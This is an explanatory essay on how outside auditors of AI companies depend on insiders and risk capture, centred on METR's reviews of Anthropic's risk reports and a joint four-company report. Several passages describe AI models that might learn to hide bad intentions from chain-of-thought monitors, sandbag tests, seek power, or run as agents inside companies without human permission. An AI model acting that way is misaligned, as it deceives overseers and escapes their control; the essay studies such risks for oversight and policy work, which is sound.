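# How outside auditors of AI companies depend on insider experts, and the risk of capture

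## Why outside auditors rely on insiders, and what capture means

An outside auditor of an AI company is a person or body outside the company that checks its claims, systems or conduct. People use "audit", "evaluation" and "red teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points) sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for quite different jobs, a confusion that a speaker complains about in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI audit as a structured evaluation that aims to identify risks and improve transparency by checking how well models and methods meet set criteria. Companies have mostly decided for themselves whether to let such auditors in, but the law is beginning to limit that choice. Illinois, for example, will require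 large developers of advanced AI to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, according to the survey of American legislation in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

Even when a company has a duty to admit an auditor, most of the relevant facts are on the company's servers and in its employees' heads. In 2025, for example, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, was reviewing the AI company Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR wanted to know whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Such a model is a very large program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training. In the later stages of training, the model attempts tasks, an automatic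 grader scores the attempts, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Safety staff read the chain of thought, or have other models read it, for signs of harmful intent. If graders had marked down suspicious-looking reasoning, the model might have learned to keep its reasoning clean while still misbehaving.

Reading the chain of thought cannot settle this, because one would expect clean reasoning both from a well-behaved model and from a model that training has taught to conceal things. Settling it requires knowing what the graders saw, which only Anthropic could check. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its own risk report. METR's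 persistence led to the correction, but METR had no independent way of knowing that the first answer was wrong.

Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the scoring process in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that the error had also affected two earlier models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* includes a guess, labelled as speculation, that reading 100 random samples of exactly what the scoring process received would probably have exposed the error. Somebody with the samples could do that in a few hours. Outsiders had no samples, and they learned of the error because Anthropic chose to publish it.

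At OpenAI, too, graders had seen chains of thought by accident. OpenAI investigated, concluded that the damage was probably slight, and showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI. But even a very weak bias in a grader can shape a model if the training run is large enough, and OpenAI keeps the size of its runs secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI staff also said they thought one worrying scenario was unlikely but could not share why. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concludes that OpenAI's case looks reasonable to a reader who gives the company the benefit of the doubt, but "absolutely not convincing" to one who assumes that it picked its evidence to persuade.

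### Forms of dependence

Access is the most familiar thing auditors depend on companies for, and Casper and colleagues divide it into four kinds. With black-box access, the auditor sends the system inputs and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets the auditor see everything inside the model, including its weights (the adjustable numbers), and retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers documentation, code, training data and the company's own test results. Black-box tests are unreliable for finding rare failures because auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

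Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, combine these ideas into three levels.

| Level | What the auditor can do with the model | What the company discloses | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read outputs | Minimal: for example, a list of safeguards and the topics excluded from training data | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
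| AL2 | Also see some internals and retrain the model on the auditor's own data | Substantial: for example, the methods and sample sizes of internal tests | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | See and alter the model's full internal workings | Comprehensive: for example, full internal test reports and the make-up of the training data | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that rests on the result |

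Access also includes time with the model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The outside evaluators Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A newer arrangement, the embedded assessment, goes beyond all three levels. Outside auditors work inside the company for a time, with close to an employee's access to its infrastructure, documents and staff. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that testing a model through an outside interface cannot show how a company monitors and restrains the AI agents it uses internally, and that only people on the inside can examine this properly. An embedded assessor could, in principle, pull the 100 samples that would have exposed Anthropic's error.

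The assessor would still have to know that the samples exist, which of many training environments to draw them from, and what a normal one looks like. Better access does not remove this dependence on insiders for interpretation, which affects even simple tests. When a model fails to answer a dangerous question, it may lack the knowledge, or it may be following a hidden instruction from the company to refuse, and an auditor who has not seen the instruction can easily confuse the two. Logs, dashboards and in-house tools contain many more such ambiguities, so an embedded assessor who works with them probably needs more explanation from staff than a tester outside the building.

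Somebody also has to choose which data the auditor sees. A company can report its best runs, or only results with all safeguards switched on. Kalkar and colleagues quote a description of an audit limited to what a developer chooses to show as "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". The selection need not be deliberate. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside software contractor to answer requests for data about its automated system, and the agency failed to give the state's Auditor General complete and timely data, despite the auditor's public authority.

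Auditors need employees to interview, and the company usually knows who is available and worth asking. Auditing organisations also need to hire qualified evaluators, but the pool is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' own workforce. Auditors can depend on companies for funding too, since outside evaluations typically happen when a company opts in to them or commissions and pays for them. Free computing time is also a form of funding, and a provider can withdraw it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African AI evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing, funding and model access behind them never reached more than partial independence. Those projects were very different from sabotage reviews at Anthropic, but any evaluator whose resources someone else can withdraw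 is in much the same position.

Finally, auditors may need the company's permission to publish. An auditor who sees confidential material normally signs a confidentiality agreement first, which may let the company read the report before release and ask for removals. Some right of this kind is hard to avoid, because a report on security weaknesses can help attackers. Charnock and colleagues would let the company redact only sensitive information, while the auditor keeps editorial control and tells readers whether any redaction matters to the conclusions. Auditors with deeper access usually have more to keep confidential, whereas an auditor with poor access and no confidentiality agreement is free to publish what little it knows.

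### Who supplies the facts

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research separates two jobs that writers on AI auditing often conflate. One is generating facts, for instance by testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack or by trying to break into a company's network. The other is analysing evidence, which means judging whether existing facts support a claim about risk. METR's review of the Anthropic report was mostly analysis. Shlegeris doubts that one organisation should do both jobs, since they require different skills.

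In the same post, Shlegeris expects that during the period of greatest risk, third parties will generate only "a pretty small subset" of the relevant facts, and companies will report the rest. That seems right, at least for questions about training, where the company has the records and outsiders would have to rebuild them at enormous cost. An auditor's skill at reasoning therefore protects readers only in part, because even an excellent analyst working from true facts can reach the wrong conclusion if a relevant one is missing.

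An auditor may see private evidence and publish only the conclusions drawn from it. Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult. It can be the only way to report on a commercially sensitive matter, but readers of the audit cannot check the reasoning, so they have to trust the auditor instead of the company.

An auditor can try to discourage secrecy by treating a company's silence as a bad sign. AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on safety, at first rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind then said they found the ratings less credible. Auditors who assume the worst make it easier for insiders to dismiss their ratings as ignorant, but giving companies the benefit of the doubt rewards secrecy.

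### What counts as capture

The word "capture" comes from the study of government regulators. Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition, cited in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. Wei, Ezell and colleagues define it more narrowly in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), where industry influence counts as capture only if it produces an outcome against the public interest. They stress that industry involvement is often useful, because regulators need the expertise. By analogy, an auditor is captured when its judgments shift towards the interests of the company it audits for reasons other than evidence.

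If an auditor drops a criticism after company staff show that it rested on a misread chart, the report becomes both more favorable to the company and more accurate. Something similar happened in Redwood's review of OpenAI. The reviewer at first struggled to judge key claims, and OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions to its own post. A reviewer whose doubts shrink after that is doing the job properly. But it can be impossible to tell correction from capture from the outside, because in both cases the draft becomes milder after a conversation with the company.

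A conflict of interest is a stake or relationship that gives an auditor a reason to favour one conclusion, whether or not the auditor acts on it. It differs from capture, which can also affect auditors who hold no shares in the company. Many experts on advanced AI hold shares in AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit and that everyone else involved disclose theirs.

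An auditor can reach a conclusion that suits the company by mistake, without any influence from the company. A team with five days and black-box access, for example, may miss a dangerous capability and report that it found none. A harder case is when the company supplies a flattering sample, so that the finding favours the company even though the auditor has followed the evidence in good faith. Wei and colleagues would treat such control of information as one route to capture. It should be distinguished from a shift in the auditor's own judgment because the remedies differ. Better access helps an auditor who has seen too little, but not one who has seen enough and prefers not to say so.

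### Four accounts of how it happens

The oldest modern theory of capture is based on self-interest. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A firm that stands to gain or lose a fortune from a rule will work hard to influence it, while each member of the public loses only a little and has no reason to organise. In the classic version, established firms want strict rules because these keep out newcomers. An auditor faces a similar imbalance. The company hosts the audit, often pays for it, and reads every sentence of the report closely, while the public benefits from a frank report but gives the auditor nothing in return.

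Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole built their 1991 model of capture around hidden information. A legislature sets the terms for a firm and employs an agency to supervise it. The firm knows its own costs, and the agency sometimes discovers proof that they are low. The agency can hide this proof but cannot forge it. If the agency hides it, the firm passes for a high-cost business and keeps an extra profit, R, so the firm would pay up to R for the agency's silence. Because side payments are awkward and wasteful, each unit of benefit to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ units, where λ measures the waste. The agency can therefore receive at most R/(1 + λ). The legislature can prevent the deal by paying the agency at least that much for producing proof, or by changing the firm's terms to reduce R.

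Two features of this model apply fairly well to AI auditing. First, the company has influence only because of the information gap. If the legislature could see the costs, the agency would have nothing to sell. Second, the favour is small and hard to detect. The agency only has to report that it found nothing, without lying about a test result, and "we found no evidence of serious risk" is a normal sentence in an honest audit. The payment could also be a future job or continued access instead of cash.

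James Kwak, a law professor writing in 2013 about the financial crisis, described how regulators could be captured without being paid. In Kwak's account, they came to share bankers' outlook because people favour the views of those they regard as their own kind (group identity), look up to (status) or know (relationships). The same conditions exist in AI evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues report "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and company employees, who often share professional networks and ideas about which risks matter, and they warn of a "monoculture". They add that such biases can unconsciously affect which evidence an expert notices or pursues. Auditors who share the companies' outlook are not always lenient, since many people on both sides fear catastrophe from AI. The shared outlook may affect what auditors examine more than what they conclude, leading them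 to study the dangers that company researchers find interesting and pass over the duller ones.

Wendy Wagner argued in a 2010 *Duke Law Journal* article that too much information can lead to capture. American agencies that write rules must consider the material that interested parties submit, and nothing forces those parties to be brief. Well-funded firms can file so much technical detail that officials struggle to process it and public-interest groups drop out. An AI auditor could face the same problem with a vast archive and a short deadline. Charnock and colleagues note that extra information about a model is less valuable when the evaluation period is short, because evaluators are unlikely to get through it. Even a company acting in good faith could overload its auditor by sharing all its files, and the auditor would then ask an employee where to start.

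Wei and colleagues studied how far any of this had happened in AI policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with policy experts, mostly American, from government, research and civil society. None of the experts was then affiliated with a company that developed general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Influence through academia came up in 10, management of information in 9, and status and the media in 7 each. Only one expert raised information overload.

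Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. The majority worried about weak regulation or none, and only three discussed the use of rules to affect competition, so the interviews gave little support to Stigler's classic account. No one suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry as Kwak described in finance. These counts reflect what informed people noticed when given a list, and do not measure influence directly. They also concern lawmakers and officials, and date from before any outside auditor had worked inside an AI company.

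### How an honest auditor can hold back

Dependence on access can change what an auditor publishes even when the auditor wants nothing for itself. The following is an illustration, with invented numbers. An auditor who cares only about the public good has a finding that the company will dislike. Publishing it would bring the public a benefit b. It would also raise the chance that the company ends the auditor's access, and q stands for that added chance. Future access is worth V, again to the public, because of the problems the auditor could go on to catch. The average cost of publishing is therefore q times V, and the auditor publishes if

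b > q × V.

Suppose b = 1 and V = 10. If q = 0.05, the expected loss is 0.5, which is less than b, so the auditor publishes. If q = 0.2, the expected loss is 2, so the auditor holds back. The decision changes at q = 0.1, where the expected loss equals b.

Nobody in this example is corrupt. The company has made no threat and may never have considered ending the arrangement, since q is only the auditor's guess. The auditor takes no money and has no wish to please the company. Cooling-off rules, which require a gap between working for a company and auditing it, would not solve the problem, because this auditor may never have worked there. Adan and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Meredith Whittaker, describe the same pressure: researchers who depend on industry infrastructure have an unspoken reason to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access.

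The size of V matters as much as the risk. If moving from remote testing to an embedded role raises V from 10 to 50, the auditor holds back once q passes 0.02. So an auditor given more access that the company can still revoke may learn more but publish less. When a reader of Shlegeris's post remarked that an assessor must lose either access or integrity, Shlegeris agreed that the tension was "pretty concerning" but said Redwood mostly avoids it because it does not depend much on official relationships with AI developers, which corresponds to a small V in the example.

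A good objection to the arithmetic is that future access benefits the public only if it leads to disclosures or fixes. An auditor who would also suppress the next finding, and the one after, has overestimated V, unless the company fixes the problems it hears about in private. Such fixes do happen, so the reasoning is tempting and not simply foolish. The choice is also rarely all or nothing. An auditor can soften a sentence, which lowers both b and q, and a report can lose much of its force this way even if it keeps every finding.

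Evidence of this kind of restraint is hard to find, because there is no payment to trace and outsiders can't tell a finding that an auditor withheld from one that never existed. A single report will seldom reveal it. Successive drafts, with a reason recorded for each change, would reveal more. Changes that favour the company are probably corrections if they come with new facts, but suspicion is fair if they don't. Kalkar and colleagues want auditors to record a plan before testing begins and to justify later departures from it, which would give investigators something to compare the final report against. A better test would be to have two auditors examine the same system, one with access the company can revoke and one with secure access, and see whether the first reports fewer unwelcome findings. Failing that, investigators can look to auditors' own testimony, such as METR's admission in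 its 2026 joint risk report on four AI companies that relationships had affected its judgment.

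## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, 2025–2026

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, another non-profit, and became a separate organisation in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. Its work includes estimating the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. METR is funded by donations and refuses payment from the companies it assesses, though it accepts free use of their models. Between October 2025 and November 2026 it published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which allow readers to follow the same auditor and company over several rounds.

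A risk report is a company's written case that the danger from its models is below some level. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties that might later arise under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling increasingly capable models. They assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful acts that a model carries out on its own and that help bring about a later catastrophe, such as planting weaknesses in code or corrupting its successors' training data. They concluded that the risk was very low but not quite negligible. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and an external review by METR.

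In this arrangement the company writes the argument and the outside reviewer looks for flaws in it. This takes much less work than investigating from scratch, and the reviewer knows which claims to test. But the company chooses which evidence to discuss, and much of METR's procedure in 2025 was meant to find out what the company had left out.

### The 2025 review

On 20 August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of the report, including the passages it planned to redact. A few METR staff had already commented informally on earlier drafts. The team could discuss the material with Anthropic employees in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic also supplied a draft of its internal review, sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 had not reached a certain level of autonomy. METR needed Anthropic's permission to talk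 to Apollo Research, another outside evaluator of the model, about what Apollo had seen in an early version, and Anthropic granted it.

METR then asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist", a set of statements that METR wanted to rely on but mostly could not check. It had first used such a list with OpenAI. In METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the organisation credits OpenAI's answers with raising its confidence that its test results for GPT-5 were not misleading. For each statement, Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm it and briefly explain why. Four of the items, in plain words, were:

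- Nobody had trained or modified the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability.
- At no point in training had anyone seen the model do badly on a test on purpose, and monitoring that should have caught this was running.
- Training had not directly penalised the model for writing about deception or other bad behaviour in its chain of thought.
- Anthropic's researchers knew of nothing else essential to judging the model's dangerous abilities that METR had not heard.

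The last item on the checklist is probably the most useful. It asks the company to confirm that nothing essential is missing from the report, and without that confirmation a company could leave out an awkward fact without lying. METR also asked Anthropic to share the checklist with its employees so that they could read what the company had told METR. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, so the public does not know which statements the company confirmed.

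After reading the answers and the draft, METR asked for more detail on five subjects, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, the automatic systems that watch for misbehaviour. Anthropic sent evidence, and METR considered testing the monitors itself with its existing collection of transcripts of AI misbehaviour. After consulting Anthropic's researchers, METR decided that it would probably learn little from the test, because the behaviours in its collection did not match the ones the monitors looked for. The reason is plausible, but company staff still influenced which tests an auditor ran, and readers know this only because METR reported it.

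METR also asked how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. This mattered because part of the case for safety was that the new model did not differ dramatically from its predecessors. Anthropic shared estimates and some of the method behind them, but METR could not directly verify them. METR's other questions were about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model, whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report, and the training pressure on the chain of thought.

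As the previous section describes, Anthropic first answered the question about training pressure by calling the pressure negligible, then found that it might not have been. METR attributed this to miscommunication inside the company. If that is right, the people who gave the first answer believed it, and an auditor who worried only about dishonest insiders would have had no reason to press them. The correction also made METR's review more critical. One of the three significant objections in the published version is that the model could have learned to omit bad intentions from its written reasoning, especially under such pressure.

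To test the checklist further, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic posted an open call on its internal Slack for volunteers who knew the subject. METR could contact the volunteers privately and could also approach other employees. By publication, it had interviewed one person, whose account was not substantially inconsistent with the checklist.

### What an interview can find

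How reassuring is one consistent interview? Suppose the company has misstated something, and a share p of the informed staff would expose the misstatement if an auditor interviewed them. A randomly chosen interviewee fails to expose it with chance 1 − p. If n interviews are independent, all of them fail with chance (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With an invented value of p = 0.2, a fifth of the informed staff would readily expose the misstatement. A reviewer would then find it 20% of the time with one interview, 67% with five and 89% with ten. If only one informed employee in twenty would expose it, a reviewer would find it 40% of the time with ten interviews.

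The formula assumes that interviewees are selected at random, which volunteers are not. An employee who knows something damaging may not want to answer a call that the employer posted and colleagues can read. If everyone with such knowledge stays away, p among the volunteers is zero, and even a hundred interviews won't uncover the problem. The bias could also run the other way, since a worried employee may volunteer because an outsider is asking, and the auditor can't easily tell which has happened.

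Volunteers may also come from the same team and have learned the same account in the same meeting. Ten such interviews would not be independent, and may be worth little more than one. METR's freedom to contact other employees was valuable because it could in principle have chosen interviewees itself. It would still have needed to know who worked on what, which insiders know best.

### Twenty-three objections become twelve

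METR sorted its objections to Anthropic's report by severity. Minor issues were very unlikely to change the main conclusion, significant issues cast real doubt on a claim without overturning that conclusion, and critical issues would probably have overturned it. An earlier draft of the review contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version had 9 minor, 3 significant and no critical issues.

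The drop in objections may mean that the process worked, with Anthropic revising its report in response to criticism and METR removing objections that no longer applied. It may also mean that reviewers softened after two months of exchanges with the people whose work they were judging. The totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. They also understate how much changed, because some issues in the final version were new, so more than eleven of the original objections had been removed. A list of the deleted objections, with the reason for each deletion, would have helped, but METR did not include one in 2025.

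Anthropic read the review before release because METR had signed a confidentiality agreement. METR describes an informal understanding that this step was meant to catch leaks of confidential information and did not give Anthropic a say over conclusions about risk. Anthropic made no modifications, and METR reports that the process did not change its conclusions or tone. This is good evidence that the final check did not soften the review, but it does not cover the earlier exchange of drafts, when any softening would more likely have happened.

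METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but acknowledged that it had accepted many of the company's answers without verifying them and that its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

### Showing the deleted objections

The next review, in March 2026, covered a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked for clarification or further information on more than two dozen points and sent Anthropic its draft review on 25 February. Anthropic revised the report within a week. METR then published two reviews, one of the original report and one of the revised version. In a summary of both, METR (2026) recommends that readers read the review of the original.

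This time the differences between the two are visible, because METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists every objection that the revision removed: two significant issues, six minor ones, and one already settled privately. Readers can compare each objection with Anthropic's new wording and judge whether removing it was justified. For example, one removed objection was that Anthropic had traced the danger of bad goals mainly to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), although such goals might also come from other stages of training.

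METR also introduced a label for issues "resolved by private correspondence", meaning that METR dropped an objection after Anthropic told it something that did not appear in the report. The label shows readers that METR had objected, but they often have to trust METR about why it dropped the objection. METR explained one issue more fully. Anthropic had used an automatic scan to check whether training tasks rewarded power-seeking, and it told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic had also done a basic human check of the unscanned tasks, which, together with other results, persuaded METR to downgrade the issue from significant to minor.

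Private information from Anthropic did not always reassure METR. Anthropic told METR that an experiment on whether the model could secretly carry out suspicious side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill at concealment, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. An auditor that merely adopted the company's view would probably have noted only the reassuring part.

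METR again agreed with the overall conclusion, but it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

### The survey of sixteen employees

METR's sharpest criticism of Anthropic's reasoning came in May, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which examined the company's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. One fear is that AI systems doing AI research could dramatically speed up progress. Anthropic had tests for such abilities, but the model now scored too well on most of them for the results to rule anything out. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

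The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all sixteen respondents had put the chance at 40%, which is not a very low risk, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported that none of its staff believed the model met the threshold.

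Five of the sixteen initially gave a more worrying answer. Three thought the replacement likely, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic messaged the five directly and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to believe that Anthropic had applied strong pressure, but noted that employees may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey.

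Following up only on the alarming answers is also a problem even if nobody feels any pressure, because it can move the result in only one direction. All five may have misread the question, but some of the other eleven may have misread it too and given answers that were too reassuring, and they received no follow-up message.

The survey's wording may have pushed the result the same way. In the opening line, Anthropic told staff that it would use the survey to rule a higher risk level in or out, and a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, although Anthropic had counted that person as thinking the threshold was unmet. The company said the respondent "was clearly answering something different". The correct result was fifteen answers below 50%, some of them only after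 a follow-up, and one missing answer.

METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its claim. METR accepted the claim anyway, because its own tests and months of public use had produced no sign that the model could automate research in an important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the original report. This shows the value of independent evidence, which let METR reject the company's argument without having to guess whether the conclusion was also wrong.

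As in March, METR published two versions. In the second, it removed its objection about the miscounted answer and a minor one about wording, because it expected Anthropic to correct both problems. It kept its objections to the survey itself.

### The autumn reviews and the private report

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026 and raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their makers did not intend) from very low to low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the section on this risk in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight because it relied only on the company's internal version of the report. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized that the reviewers doubted the method but agreed that the risk was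 low.

METR had much deeper access for the part on automated research. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews, compared with one in 2025. By the formula above, fifteen random interviews would expose a misstatement 96% of the time at p = 0.2, but nothing suggests that METR chose the interviewees at random, and it was mostly trying to understand how fast research was moving, not to cross-check a list of written answers.

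METR's access to both the public and private versions of the August report mattered because they gave different impressions of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up that fell short of doubling the pace. In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public sentence was literally compatible with that number but would still have given readers the wrong impression. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported.

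METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who described the investigation as the work of colleagues, went further in public, saying that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already, according to the blogger thezvi, who quotes Cotra in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

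In a companion study, METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. METR's estimate therefore still depended partly on how well Anthropic had measured its own models.

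Readers could not follow much of the reasoning behind the study's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader with access to it might reasonably have reached a different view. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster.

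### Does disagreement rule out capture?

Anthropic held considerable power over these publications, and METR's account of how the company used it is unusually detailed.

| Review | Anthropic's rights before publication | What METR reports |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | To read the review first, on an informal understanding that it would look only for leaks | No modifications by Anthropic |
| March 2026 | To redact sensitive information, and a general veto | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less |
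| May 2026 | To redact sensitive information, and a general veto | No redactions |
| October 2026 | To redact any part, and a veto | No redactions; minor changes after feedback, conclusions unchanged |
| November 2026, with companion study | To redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence in the companion study removed, broadest conclusions intact |

A veto can influence an author who knows about it, even if nobody uses it. In March and May, however, Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way. This made the veto harder to use, because people would have asked why if the review had not appeared. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that in October, under a new access agreement, Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's publications.

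The May review is hard to reconcile with a crude form of capture. METR said publicly that Anthropic's main evidence was poor, even though the company could have stopped publication. Anthropic gave METR deeper access a few months later. The added risk of losing access (q in the earlier arithmetic) seems to have been low for this sort of criticism.

But in all five reviews METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low. It may well have been right each time. Still, criticizing a company's argument harms the company much less than rejecting its conclusion, and can even help it, because an endorsement is more credible when the reviewer has also criticized details such as the survey design. We therefore can't tell from these reviews whether METR would publish a finding that a model was too dangerous to use. METR came closest to doing so in November, when it suggested that the company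 might already have passed one of its own warning thresholds and had understated its pace in public.

An auditor's disagreement with a company about a subject also doesn't show how the auditor came to review that subject. Anthropic invited METR to do its reviews. thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of its board, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so. METR's two reviews of that report covered misalignment and automated research. The report's most serious disclosure may have been in the section on chemical and biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which describes an eleven-month gap in the safeguards. METR had explained in May that it lacked expertise in such weapons, so it had an honest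 reason to leave that section to others.

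## METR's joint risk report on four AI companies, 2026

In May 2026, the month of its critical review of Anthropic's staff survey, METR acknowledged that its relationships with AI companies had affected its work. It did so in a footnote to the executive summary of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and listed several ways it had accommodated the companies. With the earlier reviews of Anthropic, readers could only look for signs of softening in the changes between drafts.

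METR had set out its plan for such assessments in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Outside evaluators usually test one model around the time of its public release, but companies use new models internally before then and may never release some. METR wanted to assess each company as a whole periodically and combine the results into public reports on the industry.

### From private reports to a public one

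The assessment period ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. Company staff answered a questionnaire and supplied other non-public information, such as how the company used and monitored AI agents internally and how quickly its models were improving. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources.

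METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which non-public facts about itself METR could publish, and could require METR to remove a fact or leave out the company's name. The public report runs to more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements. No company had the right to veto it. METR sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date, as notice rather than for approval, and made minor edits in response to correct details or add information.

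METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started operating on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but could not have survived a serious effort by the company to shut them down.

To reach this conclusion, METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity, and it needed insiders more for some of these than for others. METR tested means itself, using six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), an update for its supporters. For motive, METR drew on incidents in which agents had misbehaved. Some came from its own tests, but companies had reported others privately, and METR could not count an incident that a company had missed or failed to mention. METR also used the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, but these statements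 do not rule out accidents like the grading errors at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Opportunity depends on a company's safeguards, and here METR relied heavily on what companies told it about their monitoring. The exception was Anthropic, where a METR researcher had spent weeks testing the monitoring from the inside, in a separate project that an Anthropic employee started. METR hoped to arrange similar work at other companies.

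### Leaving without a trace

Any company could leave the pilot silently before it approved non-public information for the report. METR wrote the private reports before the companies gave this approval, so a company could apparently read METR's findings about it and then withdraw without the public learning that it had taken part.

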